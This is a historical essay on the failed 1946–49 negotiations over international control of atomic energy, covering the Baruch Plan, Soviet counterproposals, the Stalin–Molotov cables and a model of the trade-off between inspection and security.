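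On 29 March 1948 Canada, China, France and Britain asked the commission's working committee to stop discussing the plan. NZPA's *Atomic Energy* reports the joint statement, which a British delegate, Richard Miles, read out. It listed three defects:

- The plan would not prevent governments from diverting atomic material.
- It had no effective means of finding secret activities.
- It did not provide for prompt and effective enforcement.

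The four governments then objected that the Soviet Union would not establish "even such a feeble scheme of control" until all atomic weapons had been prohibited and destroyed. They thought it completely unrealistic to expect a nation to give up its bombs without assurance that nobody else could make any. Gromyko replied that the United States had blocked a compromise because it really opposed a ban. On 5 April the committee rejected the Soviet proposals by nine votes to two.

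The complaint about secret activities was the strongest of the three, and Gromyko's written answers had not weakened it. The complaint about diversion applied to any system that left plants under national control, so it in effect restated the case for international ownership. The complaint about enforcement concerned the veto, and several Western officials privately doubted that abolishing the veto would help.

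Soviet speakers complained that the Americans had demanded inspection and then lost interest as soon as Moscow offered some. This was unfair to the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, who had rejected inspection alone from the start, but fairer to officials such as Smith and Thompson, who had called inspection the basic issue. Once the majority had a Soviet text on inspection, it could have asked for a right to search for uranium or for permanent inspectors at a few large plants. Gromyko might well have refused, but the majority never found out how far he would go because it did not use the Soviet plan as a basis for bargaining.

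### Two treaties on the same day

The Soviet Union changed its position on the order of prohibition and control in the autumn of 1948, at the General Assembly in Paris. On 25 September it had proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their armed forces by a third within a year, alongside a ban on atomic weapons and a control body. It then proposed that the UN draft separate conventions on prohibition and control, which governments would sign and bring into force simultaneously.

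Manuilsky said this removed one of the fundamental differences that had divided the two powers for two and a half years. On paper it did, because the United States would no longer have had to give up its bombs before it knew the terms of inspection, and it could have refused to ratify either treaty if it disliked the other.

According to the UN General Assembly's summary of the debate, a delegate at the committee's next meeting insisted that prohibition and control take effect together, which was now the Soviet position too, and said that the Soviet control plan did not give adequate security. The Soviet Union had offered to change the timing but had left the inspectors' powers in its plan unchanged since June 1947. On 4 November the Assembly rejected the offer by forty votes to six, with five abstentions, as the United Nations later recorded. The six votes in favour came from the Soviet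 Union, Soviet Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia.

The two sides also meant different things by "simultaneous". Even if two treaties entered into force on the same day, a government could destroy a few dozen bombs in weeks, while an inspectorate would need years to hire staff, visit mines and establish that nobody had a hidden plant. If the three-month deadline of 1946 still applied, the bombs would have been gone long before inspectors could verify compliance.

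The six powers that had sponsored the original UN resolution discussed the matter again in August 1949. Semyon Tsarapkin, for the Soviet Union, repeated that the conventions on prohibition and control should take effect together, but he wanted to discuss prohibition first because without a ban there would be no reason for controls. John Hickerson, for the United States, replied that countries would want controls even if no atomic weapons existed, in case someone developed them. According to the UN General Assembly's *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949), Cadogan, for Britain, found the Soviet proposal perhaps "good enough in logic but not in experience". He said there would be no prohibition until a system of control had been worked out "and had proved effective".

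The Soviet offer contained no schedule tying the destruction of American bombs to the progress of inspections. A treaty could have linked the two more closely, for example by requiring the United States to destroy some of its bombs each time inspectors finished a region. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb thirteen days after Cadogan spoke.

### A forerunner of the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Goldschmidt, who had helped write the joint statement rejecting the Soviet plan, later wondered whether he and his colleagues had missed a unique chance. He argued that the 1947 proposals closely resembled the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that anyone applying the majority's 1948 arguments to that treaty would have had to reject it.

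| Question | Soviet proposals of 1946 and 1947 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have bombs? | Nobody | The five states that had tested one before 1967 |
| Who must accept inspection? | Every member | Members without nuclear weapons |
| Who owns the plants? | States and companies | States and companies |
| Do inspectors visit uranium mines? | Yes | Not as a routine |
| What about undeclared plants? | Special investigations on suspicion | Special inspections, with wider powers in many countries since the 1990s |
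| Who punishes a violator? | The Security Council, subject to the veto | The Security Council, subject to the veto |

The two inspection systems are similar in design. Both rely on accounts and visits, leave ownership unchanged and protect the right to peaceful research. The Soviet version was stricter about mines, which uranium-producing countries later kept closed to inspectors to protect commercial secrets.

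The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty fails on the first two rows of the table. The Soviet plan required the only nuclear power to disarm at the start, while the treaty let five powers keep their weapons and promise to negotiate about them. Goldschmidt found it ironic that by 1986, 127 countries had renounced the bomb without any assurance that all others would be unable to make one, which he had once called completely unrealistic. But almost none of them had ever had the bomb, and many relied on an ally that did. In 1948 the United States would have been destroying its own weapons while its main rival was trying to build some. South Africa is a closer parallel, since it dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991 and admitted inspectors afterwards, but it faced no such rival.

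Goldschmidt also doubted that the Soviet Union had risked much by its offer. He suggested that the Politburo may have promised inspections without expecting any, because it was sure that the West would refuse a plan that put prohibition first. He believed that Moscow had never again offered to open so much of its territory. But in December 1987, the year after his article appeared, the Soviet government agreed to let American inspectors visit missile bases and watch the gates of a missile factory.

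He did not think either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948, or that negotiators could have finished a control treaty before the first Soviet test. The best result he could imagine was an early non-proliferation agreement that left only two powers with bombs, and only a few each. To accept that, Moscow would have had to drop its demand, made since June 1946, that the United States give up its bombs before inspection began or on the same day.

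## What Soviet archives show about Moscow's motives

Goldschmidt suspected the Politburo of promising to accept inspections it never expected to take place, but he was guessing, without access to Soviet papers. Historians have since obtained some, which bear on three explanations of Soviet policy. Stalin may have sincerely feared an atomic authority under American influence. He may have wanted to keep foreign inspectors away from his own bomb project and used the talk of American dominance as cover. Or he may have treated the negotiations mainly as propaganda to make the American monopoly look bad.

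### The order to build a bomb

The Soviet Union had run a small uranium project since 1942. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order that gave it first claim on the state's resources. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, put a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of research, uranium mining, new factories and bomb production. Beria also took over all atomic espionage abroad. Molotov was one of five people who received the full text.

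Stalin gave this order nearly ten months before Baruch spoke, so the terms of the Baruch Plan cannot explain why the Soviet Union built a bomb, although fear of American power might. Vladimir Batyuk argues in *Начало советско-американской ядерной гонки (1945–1949 годы)* (2016), a Russian study of how the nuclear race began, that the main motive was great-power status. In his view, the Soviet Union would have lost that status if it had left the American challenge unanswered, and its leaders valued the bomb more as proof of it than as the main weapon of a future war.

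The order forbade any Soviet organization or individual to ask for information about the project without special permission. The ore survey in the American plan would have given outsiders information that Stalin was hiding from most of his own ministries.

A second order came during the negotiations, on 21 June 1946, a week after Baruch's speech and two days after Gromyko proposed a worldwide ban. The Soviet Council of Ministers instructed a new design bureau to produce two versions of the bomb, which the order called a "jet engine". The first was the counterpart of the American plutonium bomb, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946). An extract in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that the first was to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and the second by 1 June. The bureau missed the first deadline by twenty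 months.

The order shows that Stalin did not hold back his engineers to await the outcome of the UN talks. The two dates in June do not prove that Gromyko's proposed ban was a fraud, because a government that doubts talks will succeed has reason to keep working on a bomb whether or not it wants them to. The United States was also making bombs while it offered to give them up, and its officials considered that ordinary prudence.

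The project's worst shortage was uranium. Batyuk reports that mines in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Poland and the Soviet zone of Germany yielded 60 tonnes of ore in 1946 and 1,640 tonnes in 1950, when they produced about four times as much as mines inside the Soviet Union. Wallace had counted American ignorance of Soviet uranium as one of Moscow's two cards. That ignorance was more useful to Moscow than he knew, because it hid how little uranium the Soviet Union had. A survey would have shown American planners that the Soviet bomb depended heavily on a few mining districts outside Soviet borders. The international authority would then have taken control of those mines.

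### What the spies had already supplied

Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American bomb before it existed, but the Stanford historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* how slowly they acted on the knowledge. According to a summary of the book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), they felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent, which one KGB officer attributed to Beria's distrust of his own service's information. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he passed on the stolen results as suggestions in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves.

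The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the Americans tested in July 1945. Holloway wrote in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) that Kurchatov and the chief designer, Yulii Khariton, based the first Soviet bomb on this description. Khariton later called that bomb a copy of the American one. Batyuk reports that Khariton thought any other choice would have been wrong, because time mattered and whoever had atomic weapons dictated the political terms.

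This changed the value of the American offer. Moscow already had the design of the bomb, which Acheson's committee had planned to disclose last. The Soviet project still needed material and the industrial skill to produce it. Batyuk, following Russian accounts of the project, writes that until May 1949 the Soviet Union could not make enough plutonium for a single bomb. Under the American plan, the industrial know-how would have gone to the authority, so the Soviet Union would have given up its scarcest resource for information that it already had in part and could not freely use. American negotiators could not have known this, since Fuchs did not confess until 1950.

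Spies also told Moscow about American policy. Batyuk names Kim Philby and Donald Maclean, British officials who worked for Soviet intelligence and had access to papers on Anglo-American atomic talks. He credits Soviet leaders with "Olympian calm" about the American monopoly and says they knew the United States had only a handful of bombs in the first years after Hiroshima. He cites no document for the claim about the stockpile, and "a handful" is too low for the later 1940s. But if he is broadly right, Soviet planners knew more about the stockpile than American officials assumed, and they would have had less reason to fear an immediate atomic attack.

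### Skobeltsyn's complaint

Some of the pressure for a more constructive Soviet position came from inside the delegation. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised it on scientific questions, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October 1946. Beria was responsible for building the Soviet bomb, and his Special Committee evidently also helped to draw up the delegation's instructions, which gave him a say in how much inspection the government would offer.

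Skobeltsyn complained in his memorandum that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and urged it to be more active. He thought its position was weak because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. Gromyko had said in committee that summer that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control, as the Ashburton Guardian reported, but he had offered no plan for any. The Soviet Foreign Ministry's journal printed the memorandum in July 1991, and Holloway summarises it in his guide for the Wilson Center.

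Skobeltsyn's memorandum suggests that officials could argue for inspection, at least on the ground that the Soviet case looked bad without it. He could hardly have written the memorandum, especially to Beria, if opposition to all inspection had been settled doctrine.

On 28 October Stalin told Hugh Baillie, the president of the American news agency United Press, that strict international control was necessary. Holloway presumes that the memorandum influenced this statement. The timing fits, but Molotov was leaving control out of his own proposals that week. When he added it ten days later, he gave Stalin a different reason.

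### Molotov's cables and Stalin's corrections

Molotov was then in New York for the General Assembly, and Stalin was on holiday at Sochi. They corresponded in cipher, and Stalin used the name Druzhkov. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained copies of the messages from Stalin's personal papers in a Russian state archive, and Holloway introduced them in 2020.

Molotov asked Stalin in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), sent on 27 October, to approve the four points he would use to end his speech two days later. Stalin agreed. Molotov noted that they had already discussed the veto, the bomb and disarmament in person, so the cable confirmed a line they had settled beforehand.

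The speech drew immediate criticism. In *Cable No. 198* (1946), dated 7 November, Molotov reported that the American delegate and press were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals because they contained nothing about international control, which Americans saw as the main advantage of their own plan. He therefore suggested adding a fifth point that called for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies to check both general disarmament and the atomic ban. He noted that earlier Soviet disarmament proposals had also provided for inspectorates, and he warned that the government would have to follow up with something more specific, which it did in June 1947.

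Stalin approved two days later but wanted one change. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), he told Molotov to separate control of the atomic ban from control of general disarmament. Control of the ban "can and should be constant", he wrote, but control of disarmament should end once states had reduced their forces, because after that it would be "not to our advantage".

This remark is the most revealing in the correspondence. If Stalin's first concern had been to hide the bomb project, he would probably have objected to permanent atomic inspection, yet he limited only the inspection of his army. He may have expected that atomic inspectors would never arrive, which is what Goldschmidt suspected about the 1947 offer. Or he may have found permanent inspection acceptable if the Americans really destroyed their bombs. His words fit either reading, and he did not explain them.

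Stalin suggested that Molotov add the American text on inspection to his own proposals and call the result "Russian-American", rather than draft a Soviet text, but he left that choice to Molotov. He also advised Molotov to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused the veto.

Molotov produced a draft with two control commissions, one for disarmament and one for the atomic ban. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946), sent on 25 November, he proposed leaving out the words showing that the disarmament commission would be temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. The delegation could raise the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin (1946) replied, "I agree."

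On 30 November the Americans submitted their own disarmament resolution. Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 509-511*, sent Stalin the text and thought they could work from it. In a second message he proposed changes and called the paragraph on eliminating atomic weapons "the most important for us". As a last resort he would drop the two control commissions, although he had been drafting plans for them for three weeks.

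In that second message, *Cable Nos. 512-515* (1946), Molotov also, surprisingly, accepted a limit on the veto. An American newspaper had explained that the great powers could use the veto while the Security Council worked out a disarmament programme, but not once states had put the programme into a treaty. Molotov reasoned that the Soviet Union could refuse to sign a treaty it disliked, and that after signing, every country should observe it precisely. He added a doubt: "if such a convention becomes a fact at all".

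He was writing about disarmament in general and did not discuss who would punish a state that broke the treaty, the point on which Gromyko refused to compromise. But the cable shows that the Soviet government's private position on the veto was more flexible than Gromyko's July speeches suggest. It also shows that the foreign minister made a concession partly because he doubted he would ever have to honor it.

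On 3 December, in *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (1946), Stalin instructed Molotov to fight for the atomic paragraph. He disliked the American reference to treaties, since a government could delay disarmament by saying that no treaty was ready, and he preferred a Security Council resolution, but he told Molotov he need not insist. Stalin rejected only one of Molotov's ideas outright. A committee had voted to make governments report by 1 January 1947 on the troops they kept at home, and Molotov wanted to add a provision to the resolution that would postpone these reports. Stalin thought this "too transparent" and expected the other side to expose it, writing that "It is not worth granting the partners an easy victory".

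The delegation followed these instructions closely. That week, the Gisborne Herald's *Concession by Soviet* (1946) reported that Molotov had told the committee that treaties would provide excuses for delay, which was Stalin's argument. On 8 December the Australian Delegation, United Nations, cabled home that Vyshinsky, standing in for Molotov, seemed to be under orders to concede nothing about the role of the Security Council. But Stalin had left room to give way on the treaties. Either he had since sent stricter orders, or Vyshinsky, like Stalin's subordinates generally, was being cautious.

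### Fear, cover and propaganda

Of the three explanations, propaganda has the most direct support in the cables. Molotov added inspection because he was losing the argument without it, and Stalin judged proposals by how they would look and whether opponents could expose them. Neither man asked how inspection would work or what inspectors might find. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that it made sense to criticise the Baruch Plan while offering as coherent an alternative as possible.

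Still, these messages were sent to a minister in the middle of a public debate, and such messages are mostly about tactics, so they don't prove that the Soviet objections were only propaganda. Baruch's delegation also worried about how a Soviet refusal would look, as Groves's remarks in August showed, and that doesn't mean the American plan was only propaganda.

The evidence for real fear comes mostly from other documents. In September 1946 Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent Molotov a secret assessment of American policy. *The Novikov Telegram* described an "effort to establish world dominance" and cited new naval and air bases abroad, a peacetime army of about a million and a navy hardly smaller than in the war. Manuilsky used almost the same phrase at the UN in 1948, so Soviet diplomats were making the same accusation in private as in public. Novikov later said that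 Molotov had shaped the report, which makes it weak evidence about the United States but quite good evidence of what Molotov believed, or wanted his colleagues to believe.

The leadership's speeches from the first postwar winter are more mixed. In *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War*, Resis (1988) reports that Truman announced in October 1945 that the United States would keep the bomb until the world could safely outlaw it, and claimed a right to bases abroad. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed the passage on the bomb without comment but left out the bases, which is strange if Moscow was looking for material against Washington. Ten days later Molotov warned against using the bomb in international politics and promised that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy too, "and many other things". In the election campaign of February 1946, Lazar Kaganovich told voters that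 the weak are always beaten, and Georgii Malenkov told foreigners to stop trying to frighten the Soviet Union because it did not scare easily. Resis also finds that two Politburo members disagreed in public about the prospects for peace over the next five years. The speeches do not suggest panic, but they prove little about the leaders' private feelings because they were addressed to a tired population that the government wanted to keep working.

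The best evidence that Stalin was covering for the bomb project is the project's early start, secrecy and test dates. The secrecy worked. According to Batyuk, Washington had almost no reliable information about Soviet atomic research or industry in the late 1940s, so even a modest inspectorate would have taught the Americans a great deal. Gromyko, looking back after forty years, gave this explanation some support. In remarks that his son Anatolii published in 2009 and the Wilson Center guide quotes, he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

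Unlike most other witnesses, Gromyko had met Stalin and conducted the negotiations himself. But he was describing another man's intentions decades later, and his words were published twenty years after Gromyko's own death. His second sentence also complicates the first. If Stalin kept his bomb because he was sure that Truman would keep his, the refusal rested on a judgement about the Americans, and fear of their dominance was part of the reason for the bomb project that inspectors would have threatened.

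The three explanations overlap a good deal. A government afraid of American power had reason to build a bomb quickly, to hide the work and to win sympathy abroad in the meantime. The explanations conflict only over whether Stalin would have stopped Kurchatov's project if the Americans had met his stated objections. The August 1945 order and Gromyko's recollection both suggest he would not have, although Soviet leaders probably did dislike the plan for the reasons they gave in public.

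### Gaps in the files

No released cable from that autumn shows Stalin weighing the American plan as a whole, or shows him and Molotov discussing the authority's ownership of mines, its probable majority or the danger to the Soviet bomb project. Their silence about the bomb project means little, since few people were allowed to know about it and the two men could speak in person. Moscow did have the American terms. In December, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) gave the Foreign Ministry the full text of Baruch's proposed conclusions, including the clause against the veto. Gromyko added no comment, and Radchenko's collection contains no reply.

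The collection also does not show how Stalin reacted to an approach from Truman. On 18 November 1946 Ambassador Smith told Vladimir Dekanozov, a deputy foreign minister, that he had twice discussed atomic control with the president and wished to report the conversations to Stalin personally. Dekanozov (1946) passed the request to Sochi in *Cable No. 641*. Stalin's reaction would be useful evidence of whether he thought a private bargain worth exploring.

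Holloway warned in 1994 that the most important collections from Stalin's time were closed, because so few people had made atomic policy. He also warned that memoirs by the project's scientists were limited by censorship and by how little each scientist had been allowed to know. Access has been uneven since he began his research. In 1992 the Russian atomic ministry had a history journal withdrawn because it printed intelligence papers on the bomb's design, though some copies had already reached researchers.

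Radchenko's cables are also limited because they end in December 1946. The next item, *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, instructed delegates to discuss quotas without committing themselves. The gap includes the two weeks in early 1947 when Gromyko reversed his position on international management. Any instructions behind that reversal would show more clearly than anything yet released which part of the American plan Stalin could not accept.

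## Whether a trailing power could have accepted any scheme

Without those instructions, historians have had to infer whether any terms would have satisfied Stalin. Most doubt it, but they disagree about why. Some of their reasons apply only to Stalin's government, while others would apply to any trailing power, meaning a state that is behind in a technology when governments negotiate controls on it.

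### What historians blame

Joseph Nogee, an American political scientist, put most of the blame on Moscow. His *Soviet Policy Towards International Control of Atomic Energy* (1961) treated the Soviet proposals largely as a way to weaken the American position and gain time. A year later, he and John Spanier argued in a book that both governments put a "joker", a clause the other side was bound to refuse, into attractive disarmament plans and then blamed the other side for refusing. If Nogee was right about Soviet aims, better American terms would have achieved little. He wrote without Soviet archives, but Gromyko's later recollection that Stalin would not have given up his bomb supports his view.

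Historians who studied the American files found that Washington had not tried very hard either. Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government would take the risks the other required for an agreement. He also noticed, as Zaidi and Dafoe report, that American scientists put far more energy in 1946 into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing the plans for international control. These scientists were the people best able to find fault with the American plan.

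In *The Winning Weapon* (1980), Gregg Herken stressed that many American leaders expected their atomic monopoly to last for years and give them diplomatic leverage. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use it quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Herken, conclude that Baruch's team wanted international control only if it required no substantial American compromise. This helps explain why Washington did not offer better terms, but it is weaker evidence about how Moscow would have responded to them.

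Larry Gerber, in *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982), saw the plan as part of a wider American effort to build a postwar order that suited American interests. If so, dropping a clause or two would not have changed its character. Chace, in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996), was more hopeful about the version before Baruch's, writing that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. But Acheson's success depended on Stalin as well as Truman, and the consultants' report already contained the ore survey and international ownership that Moscow objected to.

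Historians who have used Soviet papers tend to be the least hopeful about agreement. Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), warns in his guide for the Wilson Center that the care Stalin and Molotov took over their UN proposals does not mean they thought agreements possible, or even desirable. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko are more pessimistic still in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). According to a summary on Open Road Media's website, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the weapon against Russia. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that pursuing it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies.

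Craig and Radchenko also argue that the bomb had made partial cooperation useless, so governments had to choose between their sovereignty and some form of international government. Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, a review of the book, calls this a Hobson's choice. The reviewer points out that arms control has come a long way since 1946 and suggests that the time was not right. The criticism is fair, but later US-Soviet agreements mostly let both countries keep thousands of weapons. In 1946 the goal was zero, which is much harder to police.

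Zaidi and Dafoe combine several of these explanations when they call the failure overdetermined. They find too little support for control in either capital, growing mistrust, muddled policymaking, and strategic obstacles that would have remained even if the policymaking had been good. In their view, only radically different circumstances might have led to agreement. They give five examples:

- The Soviet Union settles for a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
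- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear strength.
- Their leaders are far more worried about an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet project by force or threats.

No negotiator in New York could have brought about any of these. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they reason from a single case and that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Still, the strategic obstacles can be examined without knowing what Stalin thought.

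### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a mathematical model of one obstacle to arms control, the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also make the inspected state vulnerable to attack.

Their model has two states with a dispute. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or with more arms of its own. Both would be better off with a treaty that saved them the expense, but the treaty has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch violations to deter cheating. But they must not learn so much that the state receiving their reports would rather attack or build more arms than keep the treaty. A treaty can therefore work only if the least inspection that deters cheating is no greater than the most that is safe.

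This condition applies only when a state cannot learn enough through its own spies and other sources. It also does not require perfect inspection, since a cheat may be deterred by a fairly good chance of being caught. The upper limit is easier to misread. It might seem to be the point at which the inspected government gets nervous, but in the model it depends on how tempted the other government is to use what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman's condition for the upper limit can be written as:

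*W*(*t*) + *R* ≤ *T*

Here *t* is the chance that a violation is detected in a given period. *W*(*t*) is what the inspecting state could expect from attacking or arms racing with the information from inspections, so it rises as inspection improves. *R* is what the inspected state could expect from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. *T* is the total value of a lasting peace to both states. If *W* and *R* add up to more than *T*, no division of the benefits of peace would make both states want to stay in the treaty.

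As an invented example, let *T* be 100 and *R* be 40, so that *W* can be at most 60. Suppose *W* would be 50 if violations were never detected, and rises by 2 for every ten percentage points of *t*. It reaches 60 when *t* is 50 per cent, which is the most inspection that is safe. The two states can agree on any level from 40 to 50 per cent if a 40 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but they cannot agree if deterrence takes 70 per cent.

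### The trade-off in 1946

Coe and Vaynman's Cold War evidence starts in 1951, with a CIA report on disarmament in which the agency observed that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but raise the risk of revealing sensitive American information. Zaidi and Dafoe apply the idea to the Baruch Plan and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

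The minimum inspection needed was certainly high, because the Americans had very few sources inside the Soviet Union, and reactors for power and for bombs looked much the same. The aim of abolishing every bomb meant inspection had to be stricter still. As Coe and Vaynman point out, inspectors can be less strict about a limit of a hundred weapons than about a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when nobody else has any.

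The Soviet Union could probably have accepted only limited inspection safely. Inspections reveal less about a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because foreigners already know much of what there is to see. In the Soviet Union the secret police ran the atomic project, and an inspector looking for a hidden plant would also have seen arms factories, railways and labour camps. Inspection can also expose weakness, which may be as important to hide as strength. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed international inspection of armaments partly because it would reveal how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, and the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Stalin's shortage of uranium was a similar secret.

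Soviet officials also had some reason to wonder what the Americans would do with information from the ore survey and the later inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe count Generals Arnold, Spaatz and LeMay among those who argued for using force before the Soviet Union could get the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. To carry out such a threat, the air force would have needed to know where the plants were, and it would have learned this from the survey and inspections.

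Truman's government did not adopt these ideas. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles. The danger also seems less pressing in 1946 because the American stockpile was small. Nine bombs could not have destroyed Soviet industry, even with a perfect map, though they might have been enough for the few plants that the Soviet bomb project depended on. The map would have become more dangerous each year as the stockpile grew.

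Iraq later showed that a state can have good reason to fear inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating, although the Soviet Union did have a bomb project to protect in 1946.

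One possible solution is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying and keeps everything else secret. The authority might have become one. But Coe and Vaynman add that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to be impartial and to protect its secrets from the other side's spies. Moscow could hardly have trusted an agency whose engineers were mostly American.

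The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants reduced the amount of inspection needed by making any national uranium mine a violation in itself. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have made limits on tanks easy to check but badly hurt the civilian economy. Their model does not cover agreements of this kind.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces. In 1946 the two uses of atomic energy were hard to tell apart, but the technology was not yet widespread, since no country had an atomic power station. That made it unusually easy to take away from national governments. But governments would have had to give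 up control of a future industry, and the Soviet government, expecting to be outvoted, thought this too much to concede. International ownership would still have required searches of Soviet territory for secret mines.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

Even harmless inspections would have left the Soviet Union relying on an American promise to disarm afterwards. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a government promises something it will later have good reason not to do and nobody can enforce the promise.

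Even if every official in Washington in 1946 sincerely meant to give up the bombs at the end of the process, they could not bind the people who would have to carry out that promise. Groves estimated that the process could not end before 1952. By then Congress would have changed several times, and the Soviet Union would have stopped its own project and shown foreigners where its uranium was. The United States would have had less to fear from keeping its bombs than at any time since 1946.

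Soviet promises to accept inspectors after a ban had the same weakness. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, and either could want this without planning to cheat.

American know-how made the problem worse for the Soviet Union because it would outlast the bombs. The consultants' proposal to spread the authority's plants among the nations would have partly solved this. With plants on its soil and people trained to run them, the Soviet Union could have rearmed roughly as quickly as the United States, and American experience would have mattered less. But the authority would have needed years to build the plants, and the Soviet Union was expected to make its disclosures near the start of the scheme.

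The trailing power could also solve much of the problem itself by building a bomb before agreeing to anything. It would then have a weapon to trade and a way to retaliate if the other side broke its word. The Soviet Union did this, which helps explain why many later agreements became possible.

### Other offers the United States might have made

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed the earliest alternative. He wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb before they had one to use, while all three were still fighting Germany. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he had mainly made the president think he might be a security risk. Churchill already feared Soviet ambitions and, according to the Department of Energy, had warned Vannevar Bush that Germany or Russia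 might win the race for a weapon of "international blackmail". He and Roosevelt rejected Bohr's idea in September 1944.

If they had accepted it, there would have been no stockpile to argue about, and so no question of who should disarm last. According to Skorobogatov's review of their book, Craig and Radchenko trace the first signs of a split with Moscow to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the bomb project secret. Stalin's spies told him about the project anyway. That might have made frankness more valuable, since he could have checked his allies' statements against what he already knew.

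But even with an early approach, the Americans would have continued their wartime work and come out of the war with the plants and the experience. The Soviet Union would still have been a closed country with a small uranium project. Roosevelt may also have been the wrong president to try it. Zaidi and Dafoe report Craig and Radchenko's view that Truman, when he took office, was more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his presidency.

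On 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, with British support. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one without the consent of all. Stimson thought the Soviets would not take an offer seriously if it came from a large group of nations, and he warned against negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

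Of the early proposals, Stimson's came closest to meeting the objections Soviet delegates later raised. It would have stopped American production at once, kept any majority from outvoting Moscow, and given the Soviet Union a veto over the bomb's use. But the Soviet Union would still have had no bombs, while the United States would have kept some in storage and retained the people who had made them. For the Americans, the proposal's main weakness was that it provided no way to check that Soviet scientists had stopped work. It also came three weeks after Stalin ordered a bomb built as fast as possible. He might have reversed the order, but nothing released so far suggests that he would have.

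The two sides could also have acted simultaneously, with the United States giving up some of its bombs as each part of the ore survey ended. This would have answered Gromyko's complaint that disclosure came first and disarmament last. But the exchange would still have favored the United States, which could have replaced its bombs if the arrangement collapsed, while the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines secret again. Suppose the survey had begun in 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs, and the Americans had destroyed one bomb for each of 13 Soviet regions that inspectors finished. If the arrangement had collapsed after six regions, the United States would have had seven bombs left. Between 1947 and 1948 it added about three a month, so at that pace it could have replaced the other six in two months.

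Shutting down Hanford at the start, with Soviet engineers there to watch, would have been worth more to Moscow than the loss of a few American bombs, because it would have slowed American rearmament. It would also have been harder to get through Congress. No pairing of concessions would have affected the Soviet objections to foreign ownership or to a board with an American majority.

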